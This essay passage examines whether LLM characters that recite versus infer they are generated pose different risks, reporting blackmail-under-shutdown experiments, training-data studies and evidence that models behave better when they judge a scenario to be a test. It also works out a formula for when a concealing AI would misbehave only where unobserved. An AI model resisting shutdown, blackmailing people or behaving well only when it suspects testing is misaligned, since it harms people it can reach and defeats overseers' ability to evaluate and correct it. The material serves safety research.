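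Recognizing a test may not change what a speaker does next. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an online essay, describes research by Google DeepMind in which Gemini 3.1 Pro often called a scenario artificial but still sometimes behaved badly in it. In one reported case, the model identified a safety test about an AI that faces deletion and has blackmail material, remarked that the bad choice "perfectly fits the scenario", and made that choice. According to the essay, the model predicts what would be most coherent in the scene, even when it knows the scene is invented.

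If the essay is right, a change of behaviour like Perry's in the supermarket is a less reliable sign of inference in a character. A predictor could represent a heroine's house as invented and still write that she goes upstairs with a candle, because that is what happens next in a ghost story.

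## Whether imitated self-awareness is safer than inferred self-awareness

A heroine who says that a machine is writing her, and then goes upstairs with her candle, harms nobody. The claim could matter more if the speaker is an assistant that can send email, run programs or spend money. It is tempting to stop worrying if such a speaker is only repeating a convention, and to start worrying if it has inferred its situation from evidence. ("Self-awareness" here means a correct claim to be generated, whatever its cause, and implies nothing about consciousness.)

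The argument for worrying less about imitated self-awareness has three premises, each partly true: a recited claim ends when its story ends, it doesn't come with an accurate picture of the speaker's real situation, and developers can make it rarer by changing the training text.

### Whether the claim stays in its story

Within a single conversation, a character's recited claim to be generated usually ends with the story. A model can write Augusto's quarrel with Unamuno for one user and answer a tax question for the next, because the tax question contains none of the cues that made the quarrel likely. Similarly, in Šekrst's tests of a base model, most speakers who called themselves AIs appeared in stories.

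Training is different, because it changes the model for every later conversation. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person advising another. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for advice turns rude, and the adviser, still sounding friendly, starts to give subtly harmful advice. Every character is human. Another model then played the user in hundreds of ordinary chats with the fine-tuned assistant. The assistant gave harmful advice in 16 percent of chats when the user became rude, and never when the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of chats with a rude user.

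A second experiment used traits that the characters never state. The narrator describes a helper whose fingers pause over the keyboard when someone mentions a spreadsheet, but the helper says nothing and gives good advice. The researchers trained the open model Kimi K2.6 on 4,000 such stories and then offered it a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting somebody. It chose the spreadsheet 16 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent after neutral stories and 66 percent after stories in which the helper enjoyed spreadsheets.

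Characters who resembled the assistant influenced it most. When helpful advisers in the stories had one odd habit and dismissive advisers had another, the assistant picked up the helpful advisers' habit in about 50 percent of chats and the dismissive advisers' habit in about 10 percent. If claims of being generated spread in the same way, a frightened Victorian would have little influence on an assistant, and a patient, knowledgeable adviser who finds out that he is software would have more. That is a guess, since none of the stories contained such a claim. The habits also transferred much less in a base model when the researchers diluted the stories with text like that in pretraining, which is closer to how real models are trained on fiction.

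The premise also assumes that nothing prompts the model to write in the genre again. Any model that can write a discovery story will write one when its prompt calls for it, and the prompt need not come from the user. An agent's context includes the email, web pages and shared documents it reads, and about a page of production notes was enough to elicit such a story from the NotebookLM hosts.

### A borrowed wish to survive

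A character who follows Unamuno's example would look for her author in Salamanca, and one who follows Galouye's would look for a programmer in the world above, but neither would look for a data centre. If reciters have no accurate picture of where they are, their plans should fail because they are based on the wrong world.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds deny that a chatbot has a real instinct for survival, but they warn that this is little comfort. They argue that a chatbot playing a character with such an instinct could do at least as much harm as a real person under severe threat. The training text is full of people who say "I" and don't want to die, and of machines that kill to stay switched on, as in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, "I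 would probably choose my own".

The harm depends on what the agent can access. If it can use email or a bank account, a user who sends money to a swindler the agent is playing still loses the money. An emailed threat frightens its recipient even if the agent that sent it is very wrong about what it is, so an agent's inaccurate picture of itself is less of a safeguard than it seems.

The character's picture of itself may also be accurate. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds ask what a chatbot playing this part would try to save. It might be the servers, the process serving all its current users, the single conversation, or a stored copy that someone could restart later. These possibilities come from the prompt and from technical writing in the training text. Recent models have read a great deal of accurate writing about language models, so a character can recite a correct account of how a company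 runs it, much as an actor can recite a correct diagnosis.

The discovery script also includes actions a model could imitate, since its characters sometimes escape or revolt rather than despair. Nobody seems to have counted how often each ending occurs, but a model that has begun the script is following a plot in which resisting its makers is an ordinary next step.

### The blackmail experiments

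Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds had no experimental evidence for their warning. The closest thing to such evidence came in June 2025, when Anthropic published a study of *agentic misalignment*, its name for harmful actions that a model chooses while working as an agent. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 control of an email account at a fictional company and a goal such as serving American interests. The emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs. Models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did the same in about 80 percent of runs or more. The researchers cautioned that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

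Critics objected that the scenario reads like the opening of a thriller. The emails contain a threat, a secret and a deadline, so a reader who knows thrillers expects somebody to use the secret. On this view, the model was completing a plot, and the blackmail rate reflects how such plots usually go.

One reply, the online post *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, accepts that models play characters and concludes that strange scenarios are informative for that reason, since an elaborate scenario shows what the assistant character does when it has particular priorities. Anthropic's researchers conceded that the set-up was unrealistic but said they didn't want a model to blackmail anyone even in an unrealistic scenario. One critic removed the scenario's least believable details step by step and never found a version in which Opus 4 consistently behaved well.

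Anthropic's later explanation was close to the critics'. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, note that the safety training for the Claude 4 models was mostly ordinary chat, with no examples of an agent using tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting the model took the prompt for the beginning of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. Part of their evidence is a similar test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

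If this explanation is right, the blackmail is a strong argument against treating convention as safe. The company and its emails were invented, but the explanation doesn't depend on that. Real inboxes sometimes contain affairs and deadlines, and an agent that mistakes such an inbox for a thriller would send its threat to a real person. The rate of blackmail in ordinary use is surely far below 96 percent, because most inboxes don't contain this kind of material.

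Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, never misbehaved on these tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since described four other kinds of failure in leading models that act as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting with fraud.

### What happens when the training text changes

Direct evidence now supports the remaining premise, that developers can make a convention rarer by changing the data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, trained on roughly 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus about 1 percent invented documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in difficult situations for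 the third model and behaving well for the fourth.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options. In one, it chose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option. The invented documents covered the scenarios in the middle column but not those in the last column.

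| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI therefore affects how a model predicts an AI will behave, and adding good examples worked much better than deleting bad ones. Even after post-training, with a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on examples of well-behaved AIs chose the harmful option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples only in the final 1 percent of the base model's training worked almost as well as including them throughout. Without that prompt, the rates after post-training were 15.2 percent and 13.2 percent, respectively.

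In one contrary result, the model trained on extra text about badly behaved AIs did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has learned clearly what it looks like. But they ran each kind of training only once, on models far smaller than commercial ones, and the test was a choice between two written options, which is very different from acting as an agent with tools.

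The study measured what a model chooses, not whether it claims to be generated. A model that has read about well-behaved AIs may still follow the discovery script and claim to be generated just as often, but behave better afterwards.

Kutasov and colleagues got a similar result by training a model on fiction about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

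Removing stories about AI from the training data would leave much of the problem in place, because the wish to survive appears in nearly every kind of writing about people. *Story Imprinting* cites work by Roger Grosse and colleagues, who looked for the training documents that had most influenced a model's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a human struggling to survive in a desert. In preliminary tests for the imprinting experiments, stories about AIs did not affect the assistant significantly more than stories about people did.

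### What an accurate belief makes possible

Inferred self-awareness may be less safe than imitated self-awareness because it can arise from evidence in the story alone, without a cue that calls up a familiar convention. A researcher could test a model on every known plot about simulated people and still miss a heroine who infers that she is generated because the innkeeper keeps repeating the same greeting.

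A character with accurate beliefs about its situation can also plan better. Hall has no idea what the world above is like, but a speaker who knows that a language model is producing its words can work out that its developers may read them, that the conversation will end, and that the transcript might become training data. If Mikhail Samin is right that characters who understand their situation tend to take over a text, they would also get more chances to use such plans.

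The most serious worry is concealment. Suppose that a speaker wants something its developers would forbid. Acting on the wish in real use gains it G, and acting on it during a test costs it L, because the developers notice and retrain the model. If it gives a probability p to being in a test, acting pays on average when

(1 − p) × G > p × L, which means p < G / (G + L).

Suppose a speaker would lose nine times as much by misbehaving in a test as it would gain by misbehaving in real use. Misbehaving is then worthwhile only if it thinks the chance of a test is below 10 percent. If one conversation in a hundred is a test, its estimate starts at 1 percent, and it would misbehave. Noticing a feature that is 11 times as common in tests as in real use raises the estimate to 10 percent, which is enough to stop it. The speaker can therefore behave well in tests without being sure that it is in one,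 and it will misbehave only where nobody is checking.

A speaker that recites "this may be a test" equally often everywhere can't use the remark to behave well only in tests. Because the remark doesn't depend on the situation, the speaker will misbehave in tests about as often as in real use, so testing will reveal how often it misbehaves.

In one version of Anthropic's 2025 study, researchers told Opus 4 to consider first whether the scenario was real or a test. It classified the scenario as a test in 64.8 percent of runs and as real in 21.4 percent. It resorted to blackmail in 6.5 percent of the runs it classified as a test and 55.1 percent of those it classified as real. About three-quarters of the blackmail in these runs therefore came from the roughly one-fifth classified as real.

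Concealment would produce this pattern, but so would other things. The model judged for itself whether the scenario was real, so the researchers didn't control what it believed. A run that was already heading for blackmail may have been more likely to include a claim that the stakes were real, which characters in thrillers often make. A stronger test would steer the network's state towards "test" or "real" while leaving the emails unchanged. Behaviour after such remarks also varies. Nadeau describes an experiment in which Opus 4 noticed that the situation was artificial and chose blackmail anyway.

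The calculation also assumes a forbidden wish, which does not come from an accurate belief. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the model's motive for blackmail to what it had read about AIs. The most worrying speaker may therefore be one that has a wish borrowed from stories and an accurate idea of when it is safe to act on it.

### When the false belief is worse

Accurate beliefs can also prevent harm. Mythos 5 attacked real computers in 2026 partly because it had concluded that the internet it was using was simulated, and a correct belief might have stopped it. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that, while running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. An assistant that knew it was a program would not have made that promise.

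A speaker can also understand its situation and accept it. Kutasov and colleagues quote the reasoning of a model trained on conversations in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. In the blackmail scenario, this model understands its position as well as the models that chose blackmail did. It recognizes that Kyle is about to wipe it and considers using the affair, but decides to answer the emails as instructed because the company's leaders have approved wiping it.

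Developers could instead train a model never to say that it is generated, or to deny it. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues that a similar policy, training models to deny inner states, could make them less honest about everything else. It relies on earlier findings that training a model to write insecure code led to harmful answers on about 20 percent of unrelated questions, and that bad examples making up 1 percent of the training data could reduce honest behaviour by more than 20 percent.

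Neither finding involved a model denying anything about itself, so this is an argument by analogy. The analogy is stronger for denials of being generated, which are certainly false, than for denials of consciousness, which nobody knows to be true or false. Marks and colleagues predict that training an assistant to tell even a small untruth will make it a character more willing to lie. Their example is an assistant rewarded for saying that it doesn't know what its hidden prompt contains, when it could have said that it can't reveal the contents.

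### Remedies, and what a wrong diagnosis would cost

The table compares the expected effects of four remedies on a speaker that recites a convention and on one that infers from evidence. Only filtering and added text have been tested in experiments that changed the text given to models. Those experiments measured harmful behaviour, so the entries about claims are predictions.

| Remedy | Speaker recites a convention | Speaker infers from evidence |
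|---|---|---|
| Filter out discovery stories | Claims become rarer | The evidence remains, though the speaker may stop mentioning it |
| Add stories about well-behaved AIs | The script gets a safer ending | The speaker has better examples of what to do next |
| Change the sampling | Little changes, except where mistakes cue the script | Claims become rarer |
| Test the model's behaviour | Tests estimate real behaviour fairly well | The speaker may behave better in tests |

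Filtering would be the hardest remedy to catch failing. Suppose developers filter out the discovery stories, and claims of being generated fall from ten stories in a thousand to one. If the characters were repeating a convention, the problem has shrunk. If they were responding to evidence, the network may still represent the text as machine-written, but its characters have lost their usual way of saying so, and the developers have lost a warning sign without fixing its cause.

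Filtering technical writing out of the training data would do more to prevent inferred self-awareness than filtering out fiction. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may still want to remove detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use them to work out when someone is watching. A model could still learn the same thing from a document in its prompt.

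Adding good examples depends least on whether a speaker's claim to be generated was imitated or inferred, because it targets what the speaker does after making the claim. Marks and colleagues note that some useful traits, such as being comfortable with being switched off or with having no lasting memory, hardly appear in existing fiction, so someone has to write them in. But Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples gave no protection against emergent misalignment. After Kutasov and colleagues' training, models described Claude's beliefs somewhat differently from their own, which suggests that they had learned part of the material as facts about someone else. *Story Imprinting* suggests that good behaviour may have less influence when the characters who show it are unlike the assistant. More accurate text about AI would also make it harder to tell from later transcripts whether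 a character had inferred anything.

Changing the sampling could remove the signs that a character might notice, though no published study appears to have tried this as a safety measure. One way is to sample at temperature 1, at which an ideal predictor's own text gives it no evidence, on average, that the text is generated. Another is to correct the overused names. If characters infer from such signs that they are generated, they should then claim it less often. But a drop wouldn't prove that they had been inferring it, because a setting that excludes the stray phone also removes a cue for stories about false worlds. The change would make almost no difference to an assistant, which already knows from its training, and often from its prompt, that it is an AI. A speaker with less evidence about its situation is also more likely to be wrong about it, as Mythos 5 was.

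Testing suits a speaker that recites, because it will recite in the test too, but developers can spoil a test by training on it. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down temptations much like those in their tests, and the average rate of harmful actions fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Adding the assistant's ethical reasons to the examples lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and using 85 million tokens of such data lowered it to about 1 percent. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which users ask for advice, which look nothing like the tests, worked as well. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail because Anthropic had trained it on imitations of the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

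A speaker that infers it is being tested can pass without any such practice. Discarding every run in which a model mentions a test doesn't solve this, because some of these remarks are false alarms and a model that is hiding its suspicion need not mention it. Nadeau proposes steering the model or training it further so that it believes the test is real use. He also suggests recording the exact inputs that led older models to misbehave in real use, such as the events before a coding agent deleted a developer's work, and giving them to each new model. Those inputs contain no invented company that a model could recognize as fake, although an old date might reveal the test. They cover only situations in which some model has already done harm.
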